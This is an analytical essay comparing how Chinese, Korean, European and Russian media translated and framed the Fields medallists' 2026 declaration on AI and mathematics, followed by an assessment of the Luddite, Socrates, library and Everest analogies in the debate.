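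The French news site Le Fil IA misreported the declaration in an article that, by the site's own account, no human read before publication. *L’IA menace la pratique scientifique, déplorent des milliers de mathématiciens* (2026) summarizes a report by Next, a French technology site. Le Fil IA says AI agents wrote the summary and a second model checked the sources online. The headline, "AI threatens scientific practice, thousands of mathematicians lament", shifts the blame to AI. The first sentence says the declaration denounces "les pratiques d'OpenAI", a company the medallists never name, though Next's journalists may have made that mistake first.

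The summary nevertheless includes details that the Russian and Spanish reports lack. It singles out five French signatories: Artur Avila, Hugo Duminil-Copin, Pierre-Louis Lions, Cédric Villani and Wendelin Werner. It also reports a separate statement by the board of the Société Mathématique de France. The board complained of "pillage bibliographique" (the plundering of other people's publications), energy and environmental costs, rumours of blackmail, and a total lack of collective strategy towards large language models. The medallists mention neither energy nor blackmail. If the summary is accurate, the French society was angrier than the medallists and more willing to criticise its own profession.

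AI use was common in this coverage, and Le Fil IA is only the extreme case. РИА Новости illustrated its report with an AI-generated picture and put an AI-written summary above the text. The summary's first point repeats the error about AI doing the harm, and its second gives the complaint about companies correctly. RT en Español also offers an AI summary. One link in Life.ru's article has a tag that ChatGPT adds to web addresses, so somebody there probably used ChatGPT, at least to find the link. None of this proves that AI caused the mistakes, and Lenta.ru's "only on people and their principles" looks like an ordinary human simplification.

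In Italy, the popular mathematics site Maddmaths! published a translation on 12 September and invited readers to sign. Six Italian learned societies, including the Italian Mathematical Union, support the site. The translation, *Appello delle medaglie Fields*, keeps the original title almost intact, as "un grave disallineamento dell'IA in matematica" (a serious misalignment of AI in mathematics), but adds the word "appello" (appeal) before it. The word suits a text people can sign, though the medallists ask for little beyond urgency.

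The editors' introduction is milder than the declaration. The editors write that OpenAI's news about Navier–Stokes aroused interest "ma anche perplessità" (but also perplexity), and that the medallists published their letter "per questo motivo" (for this reason), to raise awareness among mathematicians and stimulate discussion. An Italian who read only the introduction would expect an invitation to a debate within the profession, but the medallists also addressed the companies and society at large, and accused companies of damaging the profession.

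The site's description for search engines gives the number of medallists as 24, as does the Economist's standfirst. An early draft may have had 24 names, or two editors may have made the same mistake.

### What the translations changed

Some of the differences between these reports come down to single words.

| English text | Translation or paraphrase | Literal meaning | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
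| "severely misaligned" | серьезно расходятся | seriously diverge | РИА Новости, Life.ru, Lenta.ru |
| "severely misaligned" | divergent profondément | diverge profoundly | Le Monde's headline |
| "severely misaligned" | gravemente desalineados | gravely misaligned | Ensegundos.do, RT en Español |
| "as a benchmark" | в качестве теста производительности | as a performance test | РИА Новости, Life.ru |
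| "as a benchmark" | como referencia | as a reference | RT en Español |
| "tool and proxy" | инструмент и средство | tool and means | РИА Новости |
| "insight" | прозрение | sudden illumination | РИА Новости |

"Diverge" doesn't allude to AI safety, but that is a small loss and may even be a gain. An ordinary verb describes a conflict of goals more clearly than "desalineados", which a Spanish reader might associate with car wheels.

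RT's "como referencia" loses more of the meaning. Solving problems "as a reference" means very little, and a reader would not guess that the companies are testing and advertising their products. The Russian "performance test" keeps the idea of testing, though it suggests a test of computer hardware.

Translating "proxy" as "means" matters most, because the medallists' argument depends on the idea that a proxy can fail. If solving problems were only a means to understanding, a machine that solved them faster would be good news. The agency's readers therefore got the conclusion without the step that supports it. The odd English phrase "proxy for achieving" a goal contributed to the problem. "Прозрение" adds to the confusion because it suggests suddenly seeing the truth, whereas the medallists describe slow, shared work.

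AFP's Spanish translation also omits the word "genuine". The medallists wrote that AI could enhance "genuine mathematical study and understanding", but in the version published by Ensegundos.do, AI could strengthen "el estudio y la comprensión de las matemáticas" (the study and understanding of mathematics). Without "genuine", the sentence reads as simple praise of AI. RT en Español kept the adjective, and with it the suggestion that some of what AI produces is not genuine.

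In a later article on the Italian site Scienza in rete, *Intelligenza artificiale e matematica*, Giampietro (2026) asks who can verify the proofs. The standfirst describes AI itself announcing results on Erdős, Fermat and Navier–Stokes. The question is reasonable for many machine-written proofs, but the medallists had a different complaint, which would stand even if every proof were correct.

The French technology site Numerama came closer to it three weeks later. Lausson (2026), in *« Les mathématiques sont infinies »*, reports that Tao, speaking at Harvard in mid-November, called for a move to "maths 2.0". He wanted mathematicians to judge one another "au tableau", at the blackboard, instead of by the number of problems they have solved. This turns the argument about proxies into a practical proposal and supplies some of the remedy the declaration lacked, because a person at a blackboard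 has to explain the result.

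## How did Chinese, Korean and Japanese media report it?

Chinese headlines blamed AI companies more often than Russian ones did, but several made the harm sound far more certain than the medallists did. Early on 12 September, the technology outlet Jiqizhixin published *突发！陶哲轩、邓煜等25位菲尔兹奖得主联合声明：AI公司正在摧毁数学* (2026) ("Breaking! Joint statement by 25 Fields medallists including Terence Tao and Yu Deng: AI companies are destroying mathematics") on the portal Sina. The same day Southcn, a news site in Guangdong province, ran *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合发出警告：AI正毁掉数学* (2026) ("25 Fields medallists jointly issue a warning: AI is ruining mathematics"), which it credited to the financial news organisation Yicai.

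The comparison below draws on eight Chinese articles, including one from Hong Kong, and six South Korean ones. For seven of the fourteen, it uses only the headline and opening lines. Yicai's article counts once, although it apparently ran under three headlines.

### Ten Chinese headlines

The colon in both headlines makes the claim look like the medallists' own words. But they stated as fact that the companies' push "is detrimental" to mathematics, and separately warned that mass-produced "true/false" statements "could destroy fertile ground". Jiqizhixin's headline combines the certainty of the first claim with the verb of the second. Southcn's also leaves out the companies.

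The Hong Kong Economic Journal (信報財經新聞) likewise reports, in *陶哲軒等25名菲爾茲獎得主發聲明 批AI公司正摧毁數學*, that the medallists accuse AI companies of "destroying mathematics". The newspaper adds in its first sentence that the companies are strangling the intellectual exploration of all humankind.

Two other headlines blame companies for something the medallists did not mention. *25位菲尔兹奖得主联名签署公开信 警告AI公司数学领域恶性竞争* (2026), published by the business site Guandian, says the medallists warned of "vicious competition" among AI companies in mathematics. But a company with no competitors could do the same harm by using famous problems as a benchmark. Xu Luyi's report for the financial magazine Caixin, *科技公司疑“截胡”人类成果 25位菲尔兹奖得主联名抗议* (2026), says that technology companies are suspected of "intercepting" human results and that the medallists are protesting. The verb comes from mahjong, where a player can snatch a winning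 tile that another player was waiting for. It fits Tristan Buckmaster's suspicions about OpenAI well, but it makes the declaration look like a protest on his behalf. Xu's standfirst is closer to the declaration, since it extends the threat to every creative occupation that depends on intellectual training.

The portal ifeng also ran Yicai's article, by Liu Jia, under two milder headlines. *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告：AI与数学正在出现“严重错位”* (2026) quotes the phrase "severe misalignment", and *陶哲轩、邓煜等25位菲尔兹奖得主联合发警告！* (2026) says only that Tao, Deng and the others have issued a warning. Southcn's editors may therefore have chosen the word "ruining" themselves. The news site Jiemian's equally restrained headline, *陶哲轩、邓煜等25位菲尔兹奖得主，集体警告* (2026), calls the declaration a "collective warning".

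Two more headlines give nearly opposite explanations of what Tao and Deng really oppose. The technology outlet QbitAI's report was posted on Sina by another account as *菲尔兹奖得主陶哲轩、邓煜究竟在反对什么：AI暴力解题摧毁人类数学精神* (2026). According to that headline, AI's "brute-force problem-solving" destroys the human spirit of mathematics. In the China Science Daily commentary *陶哲轩、邓煜们真正反对的，是“AI接管数学”的夸大叙事* (赵, 2026), Zhao Guangli writes that they oppose the exaggerated story of "AI taking over mathematics".

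The Chinese versions of "could destroy fertile ground" range from a possibility to an accomplished fact.

| Outlet | Chinese wording | Literal meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Yicai | 可能摧毁孕育思想的沃土 | may destroy the fertile soil that nurtures ideas |
| China Science Daily | 可能摧毁孕育新思想的沃土 | may destroy the fertile soil that nurtures new ideas |
| Jiqizhixin | 会摧毁孕育新思想的土壤 | will destroy the soil that nurtures new ideas |
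| QbitAI | 反而会破坏数学研究的土壤 | will instead damage the soil of mathematical research |
| Hong Kong Economic Journal | 反而破壞了孕育新思想的土壤 | has instead damaged the soil that nurtures new ideas |

QbitAI put its version in quotation marks, so its readers had no reason to suspect that the medallists had been more careful. Liu kept the "may" in the Yicai article, but weakened another claim by adding a "may" that the medallists had not used, writing that the companies' push "may harm" mathematics. Jiemian did the same, and also dated the models' improvement to "recent years", when the medallists had written "the last few months".

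### What the Chinese writers added

Liu explains the medallists' central argument more clearly than any of the other articles. She translates "proxy" as 代理指标, a proxy indicator, and adds that a measure of how well mathematicians understand their subject could become a target that machines quickly optimise. Economists call this Goodhart's law. Yicai's readers could therefore see why faster solutions might be bad news, a point that was obscured in Russian when "proxy" was translated as "means".

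QbitAI's writer, Heng Yu, credits the medallists with a worry that is not in their text. The article says they fear that AI is using up open problems and cannot replace them, because it lacks "forwards exploration", the sense of a mathematical landscape that leads people to ask good new questions. Heng gives the phrase in English, as if quoting, but the declaration doesn't contain it. The idea would supply the missing explanation of how fertile ground is destroyed, but the medallists made no claim about whether AI can ask new questions.

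Heng also lists questions that the Navier–Stokes dispute had raised for mathematicians. Does a prompt typed into an AI tool count as unpublished research? How could anyone show that a model found a proof independently if its makers had trained it on users' data? And who has to turn the proof into mathematics that people can understand? The declaration addresses the last question and touches on the second only through its general complaint about attribution. Heng admits that more discussion raises more questions, and jokes about the warning "do not answer" from Liu Cixin's science-fiction novel *The Three-Body Problem*.

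Jiqizhixin's editor, who signs as Panda, placed the declaration in the wider argument about AI safety. Panda noted that "misalignment" was originally a safety researchers' term and mentioned two people who had just left Anthropic. Joe Benton had warned that humanity might not survive the race to build machines far smarter than any human, and Jacob Coxon had written that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. In Panda's view, Benton, Coxon and the medallists were all warning that the way companies are developing AI has drifted from its intended purpose. The medallists invited this reading by mentioning "broader alignment issues", though they feared for the practice of intellectual work rather than for human survival.

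Panda also states that the letter does not oppose AI doing mathematics, only the way companies announce the results, in a rush and without proper papers or citations. This is too narrow, because the medallists also object to using problems as a benchmark and worry about students who no longer learn by solving them. OpenAI could not resolve either concern by waiting a few months and adding references.

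The article is less reliable on the mathematics. Panda writes that the Clay Institute's standard formulation concerns a fluid with no outside force, then reports that OpenAI said it had proved parts C and D of the official problem. Those parts allow a smooth force, as Heng explains.

Zhao's commentary departs furthest from the declaration. He describes an "arms race" in which companies announce breakthroughs every few days and leave mathematicians to check them without pay or credit. Media without the expertise to verify the claims then spread them. He says the only winners are the companies, which gain publicity and a higher valuation before they go public. He compares this to killing the hen for its eggs, with mathematicians as the hen.

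Much of that fairly describes the summer of 2026, but Zhao is wrong that the medallists are mainly attacking hype, since they accept what the models can do. His complaint is closer to the Leiden Declaration. His best argument is that success in mathematics is weak evidence of progress in other sciences. Compilers and proof checkers let a model practise programming and mathematics with automatic checks, but laboratory experiments and astronomical observations offer nothing as exact.

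### Korean agency copy and three interviews

Three of the six Korean headlines are almost the same: Segye Ilbo's *"AI 수학풀이, 인류 지적활동 위협"…최고 권위 필즈상 25인 경고* (고, 2026), Herald Business's *필즈상 수상자 25인 “AI 수학풀이, 인류 지적활동 위협” 공동서한 발표* (안, 2026) and iNews24's *"AI 수학풀이, 인류 지적활동 위협"⋯필즈상 25인의 경고* (홍, 2026). All three quote the medallists as warning that AI solving mathematical problems is a "threat to humanity's intellectual activity". Segye Ilbo and iNews24 cite AFP, and iNews24 and Herald Business have nearly identical subheadings, so a Korean agency probably rewrote AFP's report and supplied it to all three.

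The medallists wrote of "a general threat to intellectual work", but they meant the loss of understanding, whereas the Korean headlines present problem-solving itself as the threat. None of the six headlines mentions companies, although the articles usually do in the first sentence. Edaily's *허준이 등 필즈상 수상자들 "AI 난제 풀이 경쟁, 수학 본질 훼손"* (2026) comes closest, with a "race" to solve hard problems that "damages the essence of mathematics". Edaily also puts these words in quotation marks, though they too are a paraphrase.

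Hong Ji-hee's article for iNews24 is much more informative than the AFP report that ran in the Dominican Republic. Hong includes the argument about proxies, Buckmaster's accusation and OpenAI's denial, but leaves out the medallists' view that AI could help mathematics.

A day later her colleague Jeong Jong-oh asked other researchers what they thought, which few reporters in any language had done. The headline of the resulting article, *"수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다" [지금은 과학]* (정, 2026), roughly means that AI's benchmarking of mathematics is a serious matter. Jeong translates the declaration's title as a "serious alignment failure", which keeps the allusion to AI safety. The Electronic Times, in *AI가 100년 난제 풀자…허준이 등 필즈상 25명 '집단 경고'* (서, 2026), chose "serious mismatch of goals", which is easier to understand.

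Sang-il Oum, who leads the discrete mathematics group at South Korea's Institute for Basic Science, told Jeong that the declaration was "very timely". He explained that mathematicians traditionally don't hurry even after writing a paper. They think further, improve it and give talks so that others can build on it. He had seen little of this in the news about AI solutions. Oum also described a trend the medallists had not mentioned. A growing number of papers come from people without mathematical training who use a language model to produce a counterexample to some small problem. He said that these people often do not understand what their papers contain, and that the papers are unpleasant to read. He feared that attacking problems in bulk and reporting the few successes would cut off the young shoots of the field and leave a wasteland.

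Hyunwoo Kwon, a doctoral student in applied mathematics at Brown University, told Jeong that undergraduates and new graduate students have to struggle with exercises and get frustrated before they learn to find ideas of their own, and that a language model is "too strong a temptation" to skip this. Even when an exercise has several solutions, he said, the model readily supplies one and the student never looks for the others. His account of how students might be harmed is more specific than anything in the declaration, though it is one student's opinion. Kwon also repeated a rumour that OpenAI had offered an author joint credit to gain authority for its work. Jeong printed the rumour without a reply from the company.

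The third interviewee, Han Woo Park, is dean of social sciences at Yeungnam University. He rightly denied that the medallists' declaration was "anti-AI", but attributed to it several principles it does not contain: researchers should disclose their use of automated tools, human authors should answer for accuracy and citations, and credit should go only to humans. He seems to have been thinking of the Leiden Declaration. More usefully, he compared the medallists' text with two others. In 2015 a Leiden manifesto on research evaluation warned against letting numbers replace scholarship, and in 2026 the Leiden Declaration warned against letting AI's answers replace human judgement. In his reading, the medallists added that speed and a mass of correct answers must not replace understanding.

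### Yu Deng, June Huh and Shigefumi Mori

Local signatories clearly influenced the headlines. Five of the ten Chinese headlines name Yu Deng, always right after Tao. Deng was already famous in China, where the magazine Nanfengchuang had published a profile of him, *邓煜，诗人，数学家，老二次元* (2026) ("Yu Deng, poet, mathematician, veteran anime fan"), the day after he won his medal in July. He and Hong Wang, his contemporary at Peking University, were the first Chinese citizens to win a Fields Medal. Wang did not sign the declaration as one of the 25. Panda does not mention her absence, but does mention that of Jacob Tsimerman, another 2026 medallist, who had joined OpenAI in August to work on AI safety.

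Deng's remarks were calmer than the headlines that named him. On 10 August he told an audience in Beijing by video that AI had not yet affected his fields, partial differential equations and probability, according to the Beijing News report *菲尔兹奖得主邓煜：AI尚未冲击我所从事的领域* (张, 2026). OpenAI's announcement four weeks later was in one of his fields, because the Navier–Stokes equations are partial differential equations. That would be a good reason to sign the declaration, but Deng did not give it in any remarks these outlets reported.

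In his best-known comment, he joked on social media that if AI could solve all mathematical problems, he would go home and write his *yuri* novel. *Yuri* is a Japanese genre of romance between women. *Chinese Fields Medalist winner makes unusual AI bet* (2026), in the Pakistani newspaper The News International, centres on the joke. The Hong Kong Economic Journal put it at the end of its paragraph on the signatories, where it reads like a comment on the declaration.

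The News International also quotes more serious remarks from Deng. He complained of restlessness and impatience among mathematicians, but expected the situation to become clearer once the current wave had passed "in the next year or two". He said mathematics would "naturally adapt slowly", and he did not believe AI could reach the point of solving every problem. The text he signed calls for urgent action. A person can expect a profession to survive and still want companies to behave better now, but no reporter seems to have asked him about this.

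June Huh of Princeton, a medallist of Korean descent, was even more prominent in South Korean coverage. Edaily and the Electronic Times name him but not Tao in their headlines. Segye Ilbo puts him before Tao in its first lines, and Hong does not mention Tao. Huh's name gave the foreign story a Korean connection, but neither Hong nor Jeong quotes him on why he signed, and the Korean opinions came from other people.

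Shigefumi Mori, who won the medal in 1990, is the only Japanese signatory. A single Japanese-language search found no report of the declaration, but one search is far too little to conclude that Japanese media ignored it. It is also unclear whether Mori or Huh explained elsewhere why he signed.

### Remedies and the national interest

Compared on the four parts of a frame, the Chinese and Korean articles differ mainly in tone and in the solutions they propose.

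| | Chinese articles | Korean articles |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Answers outpace understanding; credit is in dispute; companies exaggerate | People treat solving problems as an end in itself; students lose practice |
| Cause | AI companies, with OpenAI as the main example | A race between AI companies, shortened to "AI" in headlines |
| Judgement | Destruction, vicious competition, snatching other people's results | A threat to intellectual activity, damage to the essence of mathematics |
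| Remedy | Publishing rules, independent infrastructure, control over training data | Human responsibility for checking and explaining results |

The proposed remedies come from very few sources. Panda says the declaration asks for three things: time to write results up, clear credit for earlier work, and recognition that human mathematicians must be willing to absorb the results. These follow reasonably from the declaration's complaints, but the medallists never listed them as demands. Panda admits that nothing obliges a company to comply, but sees the declaration as useful because policymakers, journal editors and funding bodies can cite it.

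Zhao criticises the medallists for offering no constructive proposals or countermeasures, and offers some of his own. He says mathematicians should write new rules for publishing and reviewing AI results, build technical infrastructure that doesn't depend on commercial platforms, and press for records of where training data come from, so that they can decide whether companies may use their unpublished work. The last proposal directly addresses Buckmaster's suspicion and is more precise than anything in the declaration. Building infrastructure to match the companies' would be much harder, and Zhao does not explain who would pay for it.

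Park's answer in Jeong's article concerns researchers more than companies. He would let researchers use AI's results if a human can explain, check and take responsibility for each choice the system made. This condition would help with the careless papers Oum described, but it would do little about a company that announces a correct, computer-checked proof and moves on.

Neither Zhao nor Park treats the declaration as a question of national AI policy. A later article, *필즈상 수상자 추청퉁 "中, AI 시대 황금기 맞아...기회 잡는 데 전력 다해야"* (2026), discusses national policy but does not mention the declaration. Xinhua, China's state news agency, published it in Korean on 26 November. In it, Shing-Tung Yau, who won the Fields Medal in 1982 and is not among the 25, calls this a golden age for China and urges the country to go all out to seize the opportunity. He argues that China must not delay because AI matters to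 commerce, national industry and basic research.

Yau welcomes proofs from both people and machines. He encourages young people to use AI boldly, and tells them that if it helps them solve a problem, they can study the solution later. The medallists doubt that anybody will go back and do so. Xinhua's own example shows how much work that study may involve. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had recently announced that he had found a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help, and released a four-page explanation and about 17 million lines of code.

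## Do the comparisons with Luddites, Socrates and an airlift to Everest hold?

Shing-Tung Yau's advice to let AI solve a problem first and study the solution later would surprise anyone who thinks people learn by looking for the answer. In this disagreement, a critic of the medallists can liken them to the Luddites, who smashed machines, or to Socrates, who distrusted writing, while a supporter can liken an answer from AI to a helicopter ride to the top of Everest.

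Searches found no article that applies any of these comparisons to the medallists, and no signatory who used the Everest image. The comparisons may come from social media or paywalled articles. The closest match is an essay from early August whose author denies being a Luddite. Readers can therefore judge the Socrates and Everest comparisons as arguments, but can't tell whether anyone meant them as criticism, defence or a question. The economist Joshua Gans used a different comparison, with browsing library shelves, to criticise the declaration on 12 September.

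### Luddites

Tasmin Chu, in *Mathematicians need to act*, wrote "I am not a Luddite" after OpenAI released ten mathematical results at once. Chu was most struck by their price, roughly $2,000 at OpenAI's rates for using the model. Chu wanted mathematicians to decide collectively what to do about AI, and objected that the gains would go to the companies' shareholders. Chu used "Luddite" in its popular sense of someone hostile to machines, but the real Luddites, like Chu, were also arguing about who should make decisions about machines and who should gain from them.

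The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machinery between 1811 and 1816 and signed their threats with the name of a fictional leader, Ned Ludd. The movement began among the framework knitters around Nottingham, who made stockings on a hand-powered frame. The frame was not new to them, since William Lee had invented it in 1589. Most of the knitters rented their frames from merchants called hosiers. They objected when hosiers cut their rates, hired people who had not served an apprenticeship, and had wide pieces of fabric cut up and sewn into cheap stockings that soon fell apart. At night, bands of knitters smashed the frames of hosiers who did these things, and often left other frames alone.

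The Yorkshire workers did oppose particular machines. Croppers finished woollen cloth by trimming its surface with heavy hand shears, a skilled and well-paid job. Gig mills and shearing frames let fewer, less skilled people do it. The croppers had asked Parliament to enforce old laws against gig mills, but Parliament repealed those laws in 1809. In 1812 the croppers attacked mills that used the machines. One letter from Yorkshire demanded an end to "all Machinery hurtful to Commonality" (ordinary people).

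The historian Eric Hobsbawm used such cases in *The Machine Breakers* (1952) to challenge the idea that the Luddites had blindly resisted progress. He described much of the wrecking as "collective bargaining by riot". Trade unions were illegal, and workers scattered across many villages could not easily organise a strike, but a hosier who feared for his frames might negotiate. Hobsbawm also found real hostility to labour-saving machines, which he distinguished from this bargaining. Even then, he thought, workers cared less about technology in general than about keeping their jobs and customary way of life.

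"Luddite", as a popular insult, does not fit the medallists, who do not oppose AI as such. Stuff, a South African technology site, quotes a similar distinction, apparently from Terence Tao, who was worried about "the indiscriminate use of powerful solution-extraction tools" rather than the tools themselves. Naomi Sweeting, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who endorsed the declaration early on, was also criticising an arrangement between people when she told Howlett that the current relationship between mathematics and AI companies was "both harmful and short-sighted".

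The comparison with the historical Luddites fits much better. The medallists hold the people who control AI responsible, just as the Nottingham knitters blamed the hosiers. The knitters objected to untrained workers, and the medallists fear for students who no longer learn by solving problems. The badly made stockings resemble the papers Sang-il Oum complained about, which their authors often do not understand. That comparison does not fit OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which was checked by computer.

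But the Luddites were poor, and many of them depended on the hosiers for their tools and pay. Most mathematicians work for universities, and OpenAI cannot cut their salaries. Jobs are not among the harms the medallists describe, although people were certainly thinking about them. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken* (2026), originally a Washington Post story, describes a meeting at OpenAI's offices in early August, where top mathematicians discussed what would be left for human experts if AI overtook them all. Tao himself had raised the issue in March, when *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) mentioned "existential risks to the livelihoods" of the skilled people whom AI appears to replace.

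According to an essay in Boston Review, the market value of mathematics-related laboratories and start-ups would pay for 200 doctorates a year for 500 years. The United States lost 200 mathematics doctorates in 2026. Nobody can spend a company's market value on students, so the choice is less stark than it looks. Still, the essayist is comparing the owners' wealth with what the trade has lost, much as a Luddite knitter might have done.

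The Luddites also had clearer demands. In 1812 the knitters supported a bill to regulate their trade, which passed the House of Commons but was rejected by the Lords. The medallists ask only that people address the issues urgently. Chu's proposed boycott is closer to the Luddites' method, since it would put pressure on the companies, though without breaking machines.

Someone who used "Luddite" as criticism could answer that the croppers lost, cloth became cheaper, and hardly anybody now wishes the croppers had won. This is a fair point about cloth, because people who bought a coat did not care whether a cropper understood how to finish it. But the medallists regard a solution as a proxy for understanding, so they would deny that solutions are to mathematics what cloth was to the wool trade, and a critic has to argue for that separately. The answer also leaves out the croppers, whose trade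 disappeared within a few decades.

Tao's own comparison suits his position better. According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*, he likened AI and formalisation, the translation of proofs into languages such as Lean, to the car. Cars were faster than earlier transport but clogged roads built for people, horses and carriages. New highways made fast travel possible but also brought urban sprawl, congestion and environmental damage. Tao thinks only thoughtful planning and traffic rules could have reconciled the two. Someone can clearly want traffic rules without opposing cars, but the comparison is weaker as a defence of the medallists because their declaration doesn't propose any equivalent rules for AI.

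### Socrates and the invention of writing

People who bring Socrates into arguments about new technology usually mean a story he tells in Plato's *Phaedrus* (274c–275b), a dialogue from the fourth century BC. In the story, the Egyptian god Theuth invents numbers, calculation, geometry, astronomy, draughts, dice and writing. He takes his inventions to King Thamus and promises that writing will make the Egyptians wiser and improve their memories.

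Thamus replied that the person who invents an art is not the best judge of whether it will help or harm its users. He said Theuth had got the effect of writing backwards because he was fond of it. People who relied on written marks would stop exercising their memories, so writing would help them be reminded of things but not remember them. Students would read a great deal without a teacher and appear wise while mostly knowing nothing, and they would be difficult company.

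The fear that students will have answers without understanding them resembles the medallists' own. Thamus's remark about inventors also supports the medallists' case, because companies that build and sell AI have a reason to be fond of it. But it does not show who would judge AI better. Mathematicians know more than AI companies about what mathematics needs, and many use the models every day, though they also have a stake in the skills that made them successful.

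A person who told the story to mock the medallists could argue that they are repeating a mistake Socrates made about 2,400 years ago. We know of his warning only because Plato wrote it down. Writing achieved more than Theuth promised, and mathematics benefited more than most subjects because few people could keep a long proof in their heads.

The success of writing refutes Thamus if he meant that Egypt would be better off without it, but it doesn't refute his predictions. In the 1930s the American scholar Milman Parry recorded singers in Yugoslavia who could perform epics thousands of lines long without a text, and few people in literate societies can do anything similar. Most of us would still choose writing over that skill. Thamus's prediction about the appearance of wisdom comes true whenever a student copies out a passage without understanding it. Schools and universities work against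 this by making students answer questions and explain their reasoning aloud. Tao's proposal that mathematicians should judge one another at the blackboard follows the same tradition. The history of writing therefore gives some reason for optimism, but much of the benefit depended on how teachers used it.

In one way, the comparison makes AI look safer than it is, because a book normally has an author who understood what it says. A mathematician who reads Euler can assume that Euler knew why his argument worked. If an AI system produces a proof and a computer checks it, there may be nobody who knows why it works. The result also differs from the false wisdom Thamus feared, because the mathematician does know that the theorem is true and lacks only an explanation of why.

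In another way, the comparison makes AI look worse than it is. Socrates goes on to complain that written words cannot answer questions and only repeat themselves. A language model can explain a step of a proof again, try an example or identify the assumption the step needs. It may be wrong, and a beginner may not notice. A patient student could still learn more from it than from a book, though the Korean researchers were worried about impatient students.

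### Library shelves

Gans recalls that as a student in the 1980s, he looked for books on library shelves arranged by topic. Someone fetching one book saw those around it, and often found something more interesting or useful. People who search online do not have this experience. Libraries worried about the loss, and for a time their online catalogues offered a "look around" feature. Gans does not know whether it still exists, and he has not been in a library for decades.

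He thinks the medallists are mourning something similar. He reads them as saying that "the journey is the point", and this puzzles him because he thinks they should have been celebrating. He writes that a new technology disrupts whatever system it enters, and that people naturally wonder about their place when a machine can do their work. He says this makes the mathematicians "quite human really". He means the comparison mostly as criticism, but with sympathy, because he accepts that people lost something they valued.

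The library example shows how a loss can be hard to measure. People don't miss books they never came across, and if AI stops mathematicians from stumbling on ideas while they work on a famous problem, nobody will be able to list those ideas either. This may be partly why the medallists offer so little evidence, and it makes their claim hard to test.

But online search only helps readers find a book faster, and they still have to read it. Receiving an AI's solution is more like being told the conclusion of a book that nobody has read. The things Gans found on the shelves were also a bonus, whereas the medallists say that understanding is mathematicians' goal.

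Gans could reply that people can still browse library shelves. He asks why they can't pretend that a problem is unsolved and work on it themselves, if doing so is as valuable as the medallists say. He partly answers this by admitting that people have "self-control issues" and need an extra incentive. His own story supports the medallists here, because he gave up browsing even though no library stopped him.

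He is also wrong that "no one complained" about the companies' use of famous problems before one of them solved Navier–Stokes. The Leiden Declaration had complained in June, and Chu in August.

### An airlift to Everest

A climber who walks up Everest gains strength and judgement, learns where the dangers are and can leave a route for others, whereas a helicopter passenger gets only the view. The comparison is stronger still because a climber's body adapts to the thin air over several weeks. A person flown straight from sea level to the summit would probably lose consciousness within minutes without bottled oxygen. Similarly, mathematicians who receive a solution without the ideas that lead to it may be unable to do much with it.

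The climb can be worth making even if the climber never reaches the top. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Timothy Gowers (2026), himself a medallist, describes trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. The theorem says that two positive cubes never add up to another cube, and that the same is true of every higher power. He started with cubes and simplified the problem by looking only at the differences between neighbouring ones. For 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125, the differences are 7, 19, 37 and 61. He wanted to see why no such difference was itself a cube.

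He did not manage it, but at some point he took the differences of the differences, which are 12, 18 and 24, and saw that they go up by 6 each time. He experimented with other powers and found a rule. If you start with *n*th powers and keep taking differences, you eventually reach a row in which every number is *n*!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. For cubes it is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, and for fourth powers it is 24. Gowers warns that he has reconstructed the story from fragments of memory half a century old. He says he learned a lot from the attempt, as we would expect from the Everest comparison.

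However, it helps Gans's argument that Leonhard Euler had settled the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier. The boy was climbing a mountain that somebody had already climbed, which did him no harm because he didn't know. An existing answer doesn't in itself spoil the exercise, but a student with a language model can discover in seconds that there is one.

#### A proof is also a route

The airlift comparison fails when the AI supplies a proof, because other people can follow a proof step by step, whereas a helicopter leaves no path up the mountain. A mathematician who studies OpenAI's explanation of its vortex may learn a technique that works elsewhere. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, makes this reply in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He writes that it may take "a village of mathematicians"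 to interpret what an AI system produces, just as it does with human work.

Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, the first Millennium problem to be solved, is the obvious precedent. Gans points out that Perelman was reclusive and worked alone, yet mathematicians offered him a Fields Medal instead of lamenting a lost destination. He adds that OpenAI's agents and the people who run them are far more accessible. But Perelman lectured on his proof and answered questions at American universities in 2003. Several teams then spent about three years working out the details and wrote book-length accounts. The medallists describe this kind of process with approval. Perelman's case shows that mathematicians can absorb an outsider's proof if they are willing to spend years on it, but he produced only one, so it doesn't show that they could absorb ten produced in a weekend.

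Someone who used the Everest comparison could therefore reply that a proof, like a route, is useful only if people can and do follow it. A mathematician could check every line of a formal proof millions of lines long without learning how to approach the next problem. The comparison fits a bare "true" or "false" best, a proof like that fairly well, and a clearly explained proof hardly at all.

Some people only need the theorem. Mathematicians routinely use results whose proofs they have not read, such as the classification of finite simple groups, a kind of periodic table of symmetry with a proof that runs to thousands of pages. For these users the helicopter is better than the climb, because they only need to reach the summit.

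Navier–Stokes is an odd example of such a delivery, because few people outside mathematics needed the theorem either. The British mathematics magazine *Plus* assured its readers that planes would not fall out of the sky. OpenAI's theorem is therefore valuable mainly for what it can teach mathematicians about fluids and equations. The medallists' emphasis on understanding is easier to defend on this problem than it would be on a theorem that engineers were waiting for.

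#### Who cares about the summit?

The Everest comparison also flatters mathematicians a little by implying that the summit isn't the point, since many of them care very much about reaching it first. Jacob Tsimerman, the 2026 medallist who joined OpenAI, most loves solving hard problems and being the first to do so, according to Quanta Magazine's profile *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026). He also worries about the future of mathematics.

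Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* (2026), a podcast recorded at the congress in Philadelphia that month, asked three mathematicians what they value about doing mathematics. The essay in Boston Review quotes the most famous answer, by the medallist William Thurston, that mathematicians advance "human understanding of mathematics", which he admitted might sound almost circular. It also quotes Marie-France Vignéras, for whom understanding comes suddenly, when "one direction becomes more dense, or more luminous". A climber might describe choosing a route in a similar way. The mathematician Collas (2026), in notes he was finishing when OpenAI announced its ten results, goes further than either and argues that what the machines produce was only ever the "residue" of mathematical work.

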